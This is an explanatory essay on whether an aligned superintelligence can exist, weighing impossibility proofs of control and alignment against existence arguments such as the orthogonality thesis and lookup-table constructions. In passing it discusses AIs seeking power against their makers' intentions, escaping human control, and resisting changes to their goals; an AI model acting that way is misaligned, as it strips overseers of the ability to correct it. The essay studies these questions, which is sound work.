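# Whether superintelligent AI can be aligned at all: impossibility arguments and the case for the existence of an aligned mind

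## What is being claimed when someone says alignment is possible or impossible

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI to act as people intend, or at least in ways they can accept. The hardest version concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Some researchers and philosophers argue that nobody could ever align such a system, and they look for proof in logic, the theory of computation and physics. Others reply that the range of possible minds almost certainly includes aligned superintelligences, even if most possible minds are not aligned and nobody knows how to build one that is.

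Someone can believe that alignment is possible in principle and still expect it to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and most pessimistic members, published a long list of reasons in 2022 to expect that, on the present course, the first AI with dangerous abilities will kill everyone. Yet he wrote in the preamble that he was not claiming anything was impossible in principle. He imagined a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of simple ideas that work robustly, and thought its readers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared such ideas to the ReLU, a function that outputs the larger of its input and zero. For decades, most neural networks used the sigmoid, a more complicated function that passes learning signals badly through many layers, before the field found that the ReLU works much better. Yudkowsky argued that people will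 have only one try at alignment and will make it with the equivalent of sigmoids.

Remmelt Ellen (2025), in *What do you mean with ‘alignment is solvable in principle’?*, objected to how casually researchers claim that alignment is solvable in principle. They typically assert it in a single sentence, he wrote, and sometimes add a loose analogy, such as that humans are generally intelligent and can align with other humans, or that other engineering problems looked impossible until someone solved them. He asked what "in principle" means, and whether it refers to particular principles or to some model of how the world works. The answer matters because a research community devoted to an unsolvable problem has no future.

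The complaint is fair, and it is older than Ellen's post. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that nobody can fully control advanced AI, made it at length in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He pointed out that computer scientists normally check that a problem is not unsolvable before they spend resources on it, and that he could find no proof or rigorous argument that the control problem is solvable even in principle. He also surveyed people who claim the problem is unsolvable and found that their arguments lacked rigor too.

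### Existence claims and universal claims

"Some key opens this lock" is an existence claim, and one working key proves it. "No key opens this lock" is a universal claim about every key that has been or could be cut, so trying a thousand keys without success falls far short of proving it. Proving it would require an argument about the lock itself, for instance that the cylinder is a solid block of metal.

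Someone can also establish the existence claim without having the key. Each pin in an ordinary lock has some height at which it stops blocking the cylinder, so a key with the right cuts exists even if nobody knows what the cuts are. Mathematicians call this a nonconstructive proof because it shows that a thing exists without showing how to find or make it.

"Alignment is impossible" has the form of "no key opens this lock". Write *S* for the set of minds under discussion and *A*(*m*) for "mind *m* is aligned". Then the two sides assert:

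- Impossible: for every *m* in *S*, not *A*(*m*).
- Possible: there is at least one *m* in *S* such that *A*(*m*).

Yudkowsky made the same point in an early passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Anyone who declares friendly AI theoretically impossible is generalizing over every possible mind design, humans included, and "it only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." He also distinguished two uses of "impossible". It can mean that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms, which is what Yampolskiy set out to supply. It can also mean "I can't see any way to do that", and Yudkowsky said that all his own uses had been of this second kind.

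Showing that something exists does not show how common it is, and this limits pessimistic arguments as well as optimistic ones. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) models AI systems that pursue a proxy, a measurable goal standing in for what people want, and derives conditions under which some proxies lead to catastrophe even after strong alignment tests. The paper acknowledges that, on an optimistic reading, its result shows only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely they are to come about. Likewise, showing that an aligned mind can exist does not show that we will probably get one.

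The content of a claim that alignment is possible or impossible depends entirely on the choice of *S* and *A*, and some choices make the claim trivially true. Suppose two people share a thermostat, one wants 18 degrees and the other 23, and "aligned" means giving both of them exactly what they want. Then no thermostat is aligned, and no superintelligence could be. If "aligned" instead means never doing harm, then a program that stops at once and outputs nothing is aligned, so the claim that an aligned system exists is true but useless.

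### Which minds

The usual definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an entity "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, 2016). AlphaGo, the program that beat the best humans at Go, does not qualify because it only plays Go. The definition sets no upper limit on ability. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the opening essay of a series on solving the alignment problem, distinguishes a minimal superintelligence, which barely meets the standard of being vastly better than humans across the board, from the most powerful AI that anyone could build at the limit of technology. An argument that nobody can align the most powerful AI does not show that nobody can align a minimal superintelligence.

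Most of the mathematics treats a mind as a program, meaning a finite list of instructions that turns an input into an output. A chess engine is a program whose input is a position and whose output is a move. To prove things about all programs at once, theorists use the Turing machine, an idealized computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It reads one symbol at a time from an endless tape. That symbol and the machine's current state determine what it writes, whether it moves one place left or right, and which state it enters next. A small Turing machine might move along a row of 0s and 1s, flip each one, and halt at the first blank. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine from a description of it, much as a laptop can run many different programs.

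A Turing machine is an idealized computer that, unlike real hardware, has unlimited memory and can run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues build this idealization into their definition of a superintelligent machine, which takes the state of the world as its input and must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. That is a stronger condition than being smarter than everyone, and their theorem depends on it.

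Mind design space is the set of all possible minds, usually modeled as all programs up to some length. If programs were three bits long, the space would have eight members, from 000 to 111, and a person could examine each one, but real minds take vastly more bits. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky draws all of humanity as one tiny dot in this space, because all humans share a brain architecture, and remarks that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. A statement about what "AIs" will do is therefore usually about some region of the space, and it helps to specify which one. Yampolskiy, for example, grants that a program that plays tic-tac-toe is in every sense controllable and safe, and his claim covers self-improving superintelligence.

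### What counts as aligned

Formal work on alignment needs a test for whether an output is acceptable. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses a judge function, *J*(*i*, *o*), which returns True if output *o* is acceptable for input *i* and False otherwise. In the paper's example, an image classifier outputs its confidence that a picture shows a cat, and the judge function accepts any number between 0 and 1. A classifier trained on examples labeled 0 or 1 may still occasionally return 1.3, but a final step that clips every output to the accepted range prevents this.

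That classifier now satisfies its judge function on every input, but it may still report 0.99 for every dog, because the rule restricts only the range of the number and doesn't check whether the input shows a cat. The proof therefore guarantees nothing about requirements missing from *J*. Melo and colleagues say openly that they assume someone has already written a judge function that captures human values, and they ask only whether a program obeys it.

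Given *J*, a model *M* is perfectly aligned if *J*(*i*, *M*(*i*)) is True for every input *i*, for as long as *M* runs. Tolerant alignment is weaker and requires only that the chance of the AI causing a catastrophe stay below a stated small bound, often written ε. An assistant that answers one question rudely and a billion others well is not perfectly aligned, but it may easily meet the tolerant standard.

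The bound has to cover the system's whole life, because small risks add up. Suppose each use of a system carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. Over ten million uses, the expected number of catastrophes is ten, and the chance of having none is about 0.005 percent. Keeping the lifetime risk at 1 percent would require a risk per use of about one in a billion. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough because rare failures accumulate, and adds that a system able to copy itself could spread a single failure.

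Still, the two standards are very different, and people who sound alike use different ones. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can be made safer but never 100 percent safe, and that anything less than 100 percent is insufficient when human extinction is at stake. Ellen asks for a guarantee that the AI's effects will, with at least some high probability, not drive humans extinct. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. Even if Yampolskiy is right that AI cannot be perfectly safe, it does not follow that Yudkowsky's standard cannot be met.

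*The Alignment Trap* (2025) contains a theorem that, under general conditions, any impossibility proved for ε = 0 also holds under the looser standard, ε > 0. The theorem must depend heavily on those conditions, because some impossibilities don't carry over. No engineer can promise that a computer will never suffer a hardware fault, but engineers routinely keep the fault rate below a stated bound. So each impossibility result needs its own argument that it carries over.

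The other ambiguity in "aligned" is between obedience and shared values. Yampolskiy illustrates it with a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops immediately in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger wants a restroom and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it drives to the gym without waiting for a command, because the passenger could use a workout. The car under explicit control obeys completely but may get its passenger killed, while the car under delegated control may understand very well what is good for the passenger but gives them no say in it.

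Yampolskiy sees this as a dilemma. Humans in charge can give foolish or malicious orders, but putting a machine in charge takes control away from humans. The example also shows that "nobody can control a superintelligence" and "no superintelligence can be aligned" are different claims, because a mind could be beyond anyone's control and still want what is good for people.

Carlsmith's target lies between the extremes. He counts the problem as solved if people build superintelligent agents, can safely use their main beneficial abilities, and avoid a "loss of control", in which AIs that seek power against their makers' intentions end up dominant. He does not require AIs to stay safe forever, or to be safe at every scale up to the most powerful AI possible. Nor does he require what he calls complete alignment, in which an AI fully shares the values people would endorse after ideal reflection.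 He argues that safe superintelligent AIs could work on those harder goals, and that if they tried their hardest and failed, humans would not have succeeded without them. A proof that nothing stays aligned forever could therefore be correct without showing that his target is impossible.

### Five senses of "possible"

Even with the minds and the standard fixed, "possible" can mean at least five things.

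1. Logical possibility: an aligned superintelligence involves no contradiction.
2. Physical possibility: the laws of nature allow one to exist and run.
3. Buildability: humans could make one by some route open to them, if they had enough time and enough attempts.
4. Checkability: humans could make one and also know, on good grounds, that they had.
5. Timeliness: humans could do all this before someone releases an unaligned superintelligence, with the deadlines and competitors they actually have.

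Each claim on the list includes the ones above it and adds a further condition. Disproving logical possibility would therefore disprove the other four claims as well, but timeliness could be disproved without affecting any of the others.

Hardly anyone denies that alignment is logically possible. *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick 2019) argues that control, at least, is not. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human, and controlling it requires a human who can limit what it does. Rudnick assumes that whoever limits a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. That contradicts the definition, so no possible world contains a controlled superintelligence.

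The argument depends on the added premise, and Rudnick himself supplies the best evidence against it. The parasitic fungus *Ophiocordyceps* makes an infected ant bite down on a leaf high in a tree, where the fungus grows out of its body. The fungus controls an ant that is more intelligent than it is. Rudnick accepts that this refutes the general rule that the less intelligent can never limit the more intelligent, so he restricts his premise to superintelligences. That excludes the ant but gives no reason to believe the restricted premise. Superintelligence is defined by who thinks better, which does not settle who can limit whom. The argument also does not rule out a superintelligence that shares human values and needs no limiting. Bostrom and Yudkowsky once suggested giving an AI its goals while it is still weak, so that it carries them into superintelligence. Rudnick replies that this would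 not be a genuine case of control, but even if he is right, the result would be an aligned mind.

Physical possibility is a stronger claim than logical possibility. A spaceship that outruns light involves no contradiction, but physics forbids it. Ellen, drawing on the systems theorist Forrest Landry, makes a roughly physical argument that the requirements of artificial hardware would in the long run push out human life, whatever goals the machines began with. Under his 2023 post *The control problem: unsolved or unsolvable*, a commenter objected that such considerations are at best arguments for "practical unsolvability, not absolute in-principle logical unsolvability". Ellen answered that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict corporate AI development. He may well be right, but the dispute was over whether the problem is unsolvable in principle.

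Yudkowsky's imagined textbook is about whether an aligned superintelligence can be built, and he grants that it can. Yampolskiy quotes an earlier remark of his that, with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failing, he would feel very relaxed about the odds of solving it eventually.

Someone can build a thing without being able to know that they have built it. A person might write down next week's winning lottery numbers, for example, but couldn't know it before the draw. Several famous impossibility results concern this kind of knowledge. Alfonseca and colleagues, and later Melo and colleagues, show that certain questions about whether a program is safe are undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers them correctly for every program. Melo and colleagues note that the lack of a general test for arbitrary AIs does not rule out constructing an AI that is provably aligned.

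Großmann calls alignment unsolvable in his title, but his text makes a more limited claim. He grants that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and denies that anyone can reliably guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment. That is a claim about whether alignment can be checked to a demanding standard, and it could be true even if many superintelligences were aligned, as long as no one could guarantee that they were.

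Yudkowsky's list attacks the claim that alignment can be solved in time. He argues that people must succeed on the first critical try, within a few years, while several competitors race toward the same capability. Carlsmith deliberately leaves timing out of his definition of a solution. On his account, one developer could gain safe access to a superintelligence and still be too late, because an unaligned one is already loose or because less cautious rivals hold most of the power.

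## The argument from the size of the space of possible minds

Much of the confidence that some possible mind is aligned comes from counting possible minds. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Yudkowsky considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are about two to the trillionth power possible specifications, a number with roughly 301 billion digits. A universal claim about these minds, such as "no mind is aligned", therefore has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and an existence claim, such as "at least one mind is aligned", has just as many chances to be true. Yudkowsky concludes that people should resist saying either that all minds do something or that none do.

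The word "chances" suggests that each possible mind has some probability of being aligned, and with that many minds, at least one aligned mind would be very likely. Suppose each of *N* minds had an independent probability *p* of being aligned. The expected number of aligned minds would be *pN*, and the probability of there being none would be about e^(−*pN*). Even if *p* were 10^(−1,000,000), *pN* would still have about 301 billion digits, and the probability of no aligned mind would be effectively zero.

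A large number of possible minds does not give us that many independent chances of an aligned one. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking one that has a favorite number, copying it, and raising the copy's favorite number by one, again and again. If the original mind wants to kill everyone, every copy presumably does too, so having infinitely many of them does not make an aligned mind more likely. Yampolskiy also points out that many strings of bits do not encode a mind.

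It is safer to read the argument as claiming only that the space has enough room for an aligned mind. The space contains every program up to a trillion bits long, so it contains an aligned superintelligence if and only if one fits within that length. Suppose that half a trillion bits are enough to make a mind superintelligent and aligned, and that the rest are free to vary. Then the space holds two to the half-trillionth power such minds, though they are a vanishingly small fraction of the whole. The size of the space means an aligned mind won't be missing for lack of room, but something else could still rule one out.

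### The orthogonality thesis

An aligned superintelligence might be impossible if being very intelligent were connected to having particular goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that there is little such connection, a claim he called the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, rather than as a step toward something else. Bostrom pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and held that more or less every point on it is a possible agent. A superintelligence could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of making as many paperclips as possible.

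The "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

The fullest defense of the thesis is Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment that Yudkowsky largely wrote. It starts with hypothetical aliens who offer a fortune for every paperclip humans make. People would have no intellectual difficulty working out how many paperclips each plan would produce, choosing a good plan, and remembering to eat along the way. If people can do this for pay, an agent could do the same because it wants paperclips. The weak form of the thesis is that such an agent exists somewhere in the design space. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient, because the only difficulty lies in the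 goal itself. Some goals are impossible for any agent, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

The aliens could equally well pay for human welfare. People already know a good deal about how to keep one another healthy, safe and free, and would learn more if offered a galaxy's worth of resources. On the strong form, a mind that wanted human welfare for its own sake could pursue it at least as well as a superintelligence that was paid to. Arbital adds the condition that a nice AI is possible to the extent that "nice" means something a person could describe and physically do if paid enough.

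Arbital takes the thesis to support two practical propositions. The first is that it is possible to build a nice AI. The second is that it is possible to fail, and that an AI built wrongly will not decide to be nice of its own accord. Both depend on intelligence not determining an AI's goal. The first would be false if every superintelligence ended up wanting only its own survival, and the second would be false if every superintelligence came to cherish all sentient life.

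*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes the weak and strong theses differently. Its strong thesis is that in any given environment, nearly every level of intelligence is compatible with nearly every goal. Its weak thesis is that for nearly every such pair, there is some environment in which they are compatible. The paper's counterexamples refute the strong thesis but not the weak one. The weak thesis is not enough to show that an aligned superintelligence is possible in our universe, because the environment in which intelligence and kindness are compatible might not be ours.

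### Infinitely many integers and no exception

In 2016 the mathematician Anton Geraschenko, in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, compared the argument from size to claiming that some integer must have two distinct prime factorizations because "there are so many integers". A prime factorization is a whole number written as a product of primes, as in 60 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 5. The claim is false even though there are infinitely many integers.

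If some numbers had two different prime factorizations, there would be a smallest such number. Any prime *p* in its first factorization divides the number, so it also divides the product of the primes in the second. A prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, and these factors are themselves prime, so one of them is *p*. Cancelling *p* from both factorizations leaves a smaller number with two different factorizations, which is a contradiction, so no such number exists. The proof does not depend on how many integers there are, because the properties of multiplication rule out every integer as a counterexample.

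The abundance of integers does guarantee that some integer spells out the whole of *Hamlet* in its digits, with 01 for A, 02 for B and so on. An integer's digits can be any sequence, so the first thousand don't restrict the next thousand.

Geraschenko tested the argument from size on minds with circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. It starts with a cherry and pays a cent to swap it for a banana, another cent to swap the banana for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a cherry. It is then back where it started, three cents poorer and willing to go around again. A short program can behave like this, so minds with circular preferences certainly exist. But the argument from size would also imply that arbitrarily powerful minds with circular preferences exist, which is doubtful, because anyone who notices the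 loop can drain such a mind of its resources. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis told Geraschenko that circular preferences don't count as goals. He replied that there are probably other restrictions too, which people will discover as they understand intelligence better. The thesis is true by definition if "goal" means whatever a powerful mind can want, but he thought it was probably false if "goal" means anything that present knowledge doesn't exclude.

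Yudkowsky agreed that the argument from size, if taken as the whole case, would prove far too much, including that agents with circular preferences are possible. He said it is useful for correcting the view of "AI" as a strange new species, where the question is what the species wants. For the rest of the case, he relied on the later arguments on Arbital's list. He added that nothing he cared about changes if one considers only agents without circular preferences, because "a friendly one should still exist, a paperclip maximizer should still exist."

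That answers the circular case but doesn't rule out restrictions that nobody has found. Large numbers make a property likely when it depends on details that can vary freely, such as whether a string of digits spells *Hamlet* or which number a mind likes best. They don't help if the property contradicts itself or a theorem excludes it. When nobody knows whether such a theorem exists, as with "superintelligent and devoted to human welfare", we cannot find out by counting possible minds. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, remarks that any particular law of physics would have looked wildly improbable to people speculating long before its discovery. A law that ties intelligence to motivation could look improbable to us for the same reason.

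### The arguments that do not depend on numbers

A good test of the remaining arguments, from Arbital, is whether each would also prove that some brilliant minds believe 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital grants that the argument from size fails this test. Minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5 may well exist, but they could be weak, crippled by other defects or very hard to specify. Someone who finds a love of paperclips just as absurd could say the same of paperclip maximizers.

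Arbital's next argument comes from David Hume, who noticed that writers on morality slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. A mind can predict how many paperclips a plan would produce without any opinion on whether paperclips are good. So two minds could have the same knowledge and the same skill at prediction but rank the predicted outcomes differently. The careful version of this argument is that preferences are not among the facts that physics describes, so changing how a mind ranks outcomes need not damage its understanding of physics. Arithmetic is different, because a mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will miscount its supplies. A careless version is that every judgment has causes, and different causes would produce a different judgment. That version fails because it applies equally well to arithmetic.

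Another objection is that a mind with a silly goal would be a poor scientist because it has no curiosity. Arbital replies that if you can see that curiosity would lead to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer can see it too, and will do the research to get more paperclips. No similar argument shows that a mind with false arithmetic could be a good scientist.

Arbital also imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he does not want murders and expects that taking the pill would lead to them. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maximizer would refuse to become a lover of humanity, and a lover of humanity would refuse to become a paperclip maximizer. This reasoning does not work for false beliefs. A skeptic could argue that a mind that thinks the sky is green will not want to believe it is blue, since it would consider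 that belief false. But a sensible mind will still check a camera and change its belief if the camera shows blue, while no camera reading gives a paperclip maximizer a reason to want something else.

Geraschenko also pointed out that the Gandhi argument shows an agent would try to keep its goals, but not that it could become arbitrarily powerful while keeping them. Whether it could is a question for the mathematics of agents that trust their own successors. According to Arbital, the strongest support comes from directly specifying agents whose goals can be freely chosen.

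### What a denier has to accept

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, shifted the burden of proof. Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended a slightly narrower thesis, which leaves out goals too complex for the agent to handle and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He then listed what someone must believe who says that no efficient agent could have some goal *G*. With human welfare as *G*, the list reads:

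1. No efficient algorithm that could run in the real world aims at human welfare.
2. A being that cared about human welfare and had arbitrarily great intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design one.
3. A human society determined to design one would fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
4. A rich society that was strongly motivated to promote human welfare could not do so.
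5. The same goes for every possible alien society.
6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, could produce a highly efficient intelligence that aims at human welfare.
7. No evolutionary pressure could produce one either.

Armstrong called these "extraordinarily strong claims" and thought the fourth ran against everything we know about human nature. He also said that the others all derive from the first and only illustrate how strong it is. This limits the force of the list, because someone who thinks alignment is impossible already believes that a million years of work would fail. The fourth claim is more effective against that view because it concerns something people can observe. Societies have deliberately wiped out smallpox and cut child mortality. But a society is not a superintelligence, so a determined skeptic can still say that the barrier lies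 somewhere above the human level.

The second claim has another weakness. Armstrong's example of a being with unlimited resources was AIXI, an idealized agent that chooses whatever actions it expects to earn the most reward. Commenting on the draft of *General purpose intelligence* that Armstrong had posted online, Yudkowsky objected that AIXI can maximize only a signal that reaches its senses, and cannot be given a goal about the world outside. The published paper accordingly refers to "measurable" goals that can be paired with a reward signal, and sets aside the difficulties of measuring them. Assuming that a goal can be measured is modest when the goal is to make paperclips, but much of the dispute over alignment is about whether anyone can measure human welfare.

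Armstrong's best argument for the step above human level uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers people's questions about the world, including what would follow from a decision. If an oracle is connected to a human-level AI that cares about human welfare, the human-level AI can ask what each of its options would lead to and choose the best. Together they form a superintelligence with human welfare as its goal. Someone who denies that such a system can exist must therefore deny that oracles can exist. That is hard to defend, because every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions. The combined system could still do harm by asking the wrong question or misjudging an answer, so the argument supports tolerant alignment much better than perfect alignment.

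Armstrong distinguished two ways for orthogonality to fail. Convergence would mean that all superintelligences designed by humans end up with one of a few goals. Incompleteness would mean only that large categories of goals are unreachable. He admitted that incompleteness is more plausible and that his arguments work less well against it.

If orthogonality fails for some goals, the prospects for alignment depend on which ones. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in the comments on Arbital's entry that when he imagined orthogonality failing, it seemed much more likely to fail for human values than for the goal of making paperclips. He suggested that systems that only want to spread and expand their influence might have a built-in advantage, because a system with any other goal must keep working to stop parts of itself from proliferating for their own sake. A complex goal might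 also take more work to apply to every small decision.

Yet Christiano's worry was about efficiency, and he gave rough numbers. Suppose two projects race, the more productive one wins, and luck typically moves each project's productivity up or down by a factor of two. Then a project with a 5 percent handicap still wins about 48 percent of the time. He called a loss of that size regrettable but certainly not catastrophic. Such a handicap would refute the strong form of orthogonality, at least as he understood it, but not the existence claim, since a superintelligence that is 5 percent less efficient than its rivals is still a superintelligence.

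### Would a very intelligent mind become good by itself?

Armstrong wrote the paper to rebut a different view, that a sufficiently smart AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine." *The Superwisdom Thesis*, a recent forum essay, defends this view. It argues that recognizing objective value is part of intelligence, so any system able to improve itself repeatedly must recognize value in ethics as well as in geometry. One of its examples is the hexagon, which covers a flat surface with the least total perimeter. Any good enough mind would discover that fact, including a paperclip maximizer, which might use it to design its warehouses. But knowing that a shape is efficient is different from wanting the world to contain flourishing people, and the essay doesn't explain how one leads to the other.

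*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The paper therefore calls evolved intelligence "inherently value-laden". That may well be true of every animal, but the orthogonality thesis is about all possible minds, not only evolved ones. The values in question are also the organism's own survival and flourishing, and a mind that has them need not care about anyone else's.

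The most careful version comes from Müller and Cannon (2021), who argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the usual argument for AI risk switches between two senses of intelligence. People imagine something like a human mind with more of everything when they predict that superintelligence will escape human control, and humans can reflect on their goals and revise them. But people mean only skill at reaching a given goal when they claim that any intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon argue that a person raised to count grains of sand could come to see that as pointless, and that it would be strange if a superintelligence could not.

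Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, grants that a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, since by definition it exceeds humans in virtually every domain. The dispute is over whether reflection would change its final goals. Usually it won't if the superintelligence judges a proposed new goal by its present goals, as Gandhi does with the pill. Bostrom lists some exceptions. An agent might change a final goal to make itself trustworthy to others, or because it has a goal about what its own goals should be. He also argues that orthogonality could hold even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, because a mind might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

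The decision theorist Wei Dai thought Armstrong had dismissed the possibility too quickly. In a comment on the draft, he suggested that a mind may need some general philosophical ability to keep improving itself past a certain point, and that the same ability may lead it to settle on one particular goal. Armstrong replied that he wanted to show this was very unlikely, not impossible. Wei Dai still thought it was more likely than that. Nobody has a good way to settle the question, because nobody can say precisely what the ability would be.

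Belief in moral insight supports the existence claim, because if every superintelligence becomes good, then good superintelligences can exist. Moral insight would threaten humans only if the truth it revealed were hostile to them, and Müller and Cannon briefly raise the possibility that ending the human species is the most ethical course. But believers have to give up control. Armstrong (2012), in *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence*, pointed out that if any superintelligence will inevitably converge on the true morality, its makers can do nothing to prevent this. A commenter replied that believers would gladly accept this and approve of whatever the machine did. Armstrong said he was addressing philosophers who believe both that superintelligence will find the true morality and that humans will stay in control of it. Another commenter added that people would still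 want control in the meantime, in case the machine destroyed the Earth before it reached the true morality.

### From possible to practical

Bostrom put the most important qualification to his orthogonality thesis in a footnote. The thesis implies that nearly any combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, but not that it would be practically easy to give a superintelligence "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal", even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence. Elsewhere in the paper he says an AI that counts sand would be easier to create than one with humanlike values.

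Many readers have missed this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* attributes the mistake to the name, since "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in technical speech. It reports an informal poll in which 14 of 16 people chose the answer that the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a second poll, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Someone who takes the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are independent can conclude that an AI's goals are a random draw from an enormous space, and therefore almost certainly hostile. But AI developers do not pick AIs at random, and nearly all of them want an AI that people can live with. If such an AI were about as easy to build as any other kind, most advanced AIs would be friendly, and the orthogonality thesis would still be true.

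Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* concludes from the size of the space only that if most minds seem likely to have some property we dislike, we can "maybe" find a special case that lacks it. To get from there to a nice AI that someone actually builds, Arbital adds the premise that at least one development method feasible for humans lets the builder choose the goal. It calls this premise value loadability, and the size of the space does not support it.

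Toward the end of his draft, Armstrong predicted that the thesis would matter less as the technology matured, and that by the eve of the first superintelligent AI it would "likely have pretty much collapsed". An AI with any goal would still be possible in theory, but people would know by then which methods the builders were using and whether those methods worked. The AI would probably have either the goal its designers wanted or one that reflected some particular mistake.

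## Attempts to prove existence by describing an aligned system

Describing an aligned mind could show that one is possible, which counting possible minds cannot do. Several people have tried, mostly on internet forums, and the comments under their posts contain some of the best criticism. The system they describe must be superintelligent, aligned and physically possible, and most attempts meet two of these requirements by giving up the third.

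### A table with the right answer in every row

In 2024 Roko Mijic, who writes on the forum LessWrong as Roko, posted a nonconstructive proof that an aligned superintelligence is possible. It goes roughly like this:

1. Take every state of the world that people could bring about by following some list of instructions. Roko assumes that no list needs more bits than there are neurons in all the human brains on Earth, which is about 7 × 10^20. So there are finitely many lists, and finitely many states.
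2. Rank the states from worst to best. A finite ranking has a top entry.
3. Some course of action leads to the top state. Write a table with one row for every input a machine could receive, and put the right action next to each input.
4. Any finite table can take the form of a circuit, a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates.
5. A superintelligence is a computational process, and so is this circuit. It achieves the best possible outcome, so it is an aligned superintelligence.

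For example, a thermostat whose sensor sends two bits needs a table with only four rows, such as "much too cold: heat on high" and "too warm: heat off".

The ranking in step 2 must not contain loops. Geraschenko's agent with circular preferences, for example, has no best fruit among the three. One commenter doubted that human preferences are coherent enough to rank the states of the world. Roko answered that alignment means turning a given ordering of preferences into actions, so finding the ordering is a separate problem. The commenter thought people would have to solve that problem before "alignment" meant anything.

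Step 5 is the weakest. Every superintelligence may be a circuit of some sort, and the table is a circuit, but it doesn't follow that the table is a superintelligence. Roko replied that anything that achieves the best possible outcome deserves the name, and asked what else a superintelligence would need. A commenter answered that it would have to be more intelligent than any human, and offered a parody of the argument. Suppose we reach the best possible outcome by some method. Call the method "a superintelligence". Then a superintelligence can produce the best possible outcome. The parody would not persuade anyone who doubted that conclusion beforehand.

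The commenter is right, but a small change repairs the proof. A judge function *J* specifies which outputs are acceptable for each input, and each row of the table contains the most capable acceptable output. A chess position gets the best move, a request for a proof gets a correct proof, and a request for a bioweapon gets a refusal. The table satisfies *J* on every input, as long as every input has at least one acceptable output. It also greatly outperforms people wherever acceptable answers better than theirs exist, which must be true in most fields. If performance is the test of superintelligence, the table is a perfectly aligned superintelligence, so the idea of one involves no contradiction.

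Some philosophers would deny that the table is intelligent at all. Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a vast list, and argued that it would have no intelligence however well it talked. Blockhead could be superintelligent by the usual definition, which concerns only performance. But it has no goals and makes no plans, so its existence can't show that a mind with goals and plans could be aligned.

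Another commenter objected that people want a process that stays good indefinitely, not just to reach a good state and stop there, and that the properties they want this process to have might conflict. Perhaps every history that contains a superintelligence carries a large chance of disaster, while some histories without one do not. The commenter gave the example of a civilization with superintelligence that might run quantum gravity experiments that look safe by any reasonable estimate but destroy everything nearby. A less capable civilization would never get that far.

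Roko replied that the same argument works for processes if each row of the table contains everything the machine has observed so far instead of a single input. If the machine runs for a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many such tables, and one of them must be best. Without an end date, there may be no best table. Suppose a prize grows by a dollar every day until someone claims it. If the world lasts a thousand days, the best plan is to claim the prize on the last day. But if the world lasts forever, waiting one more day always beats claiming it now, and waiting forever earns nothing. This leaves a gap in the proof but doesn't show that alignment is impossible, because alignment requires an acceptable plan, not the best one.

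But the best process might still be a bad one. Roko answered that if a team of humans could keep the chance of disaster small, a lookup table with the same outputs could too. This works, but a machine that only does what a human team would do shows no superhuman ability.

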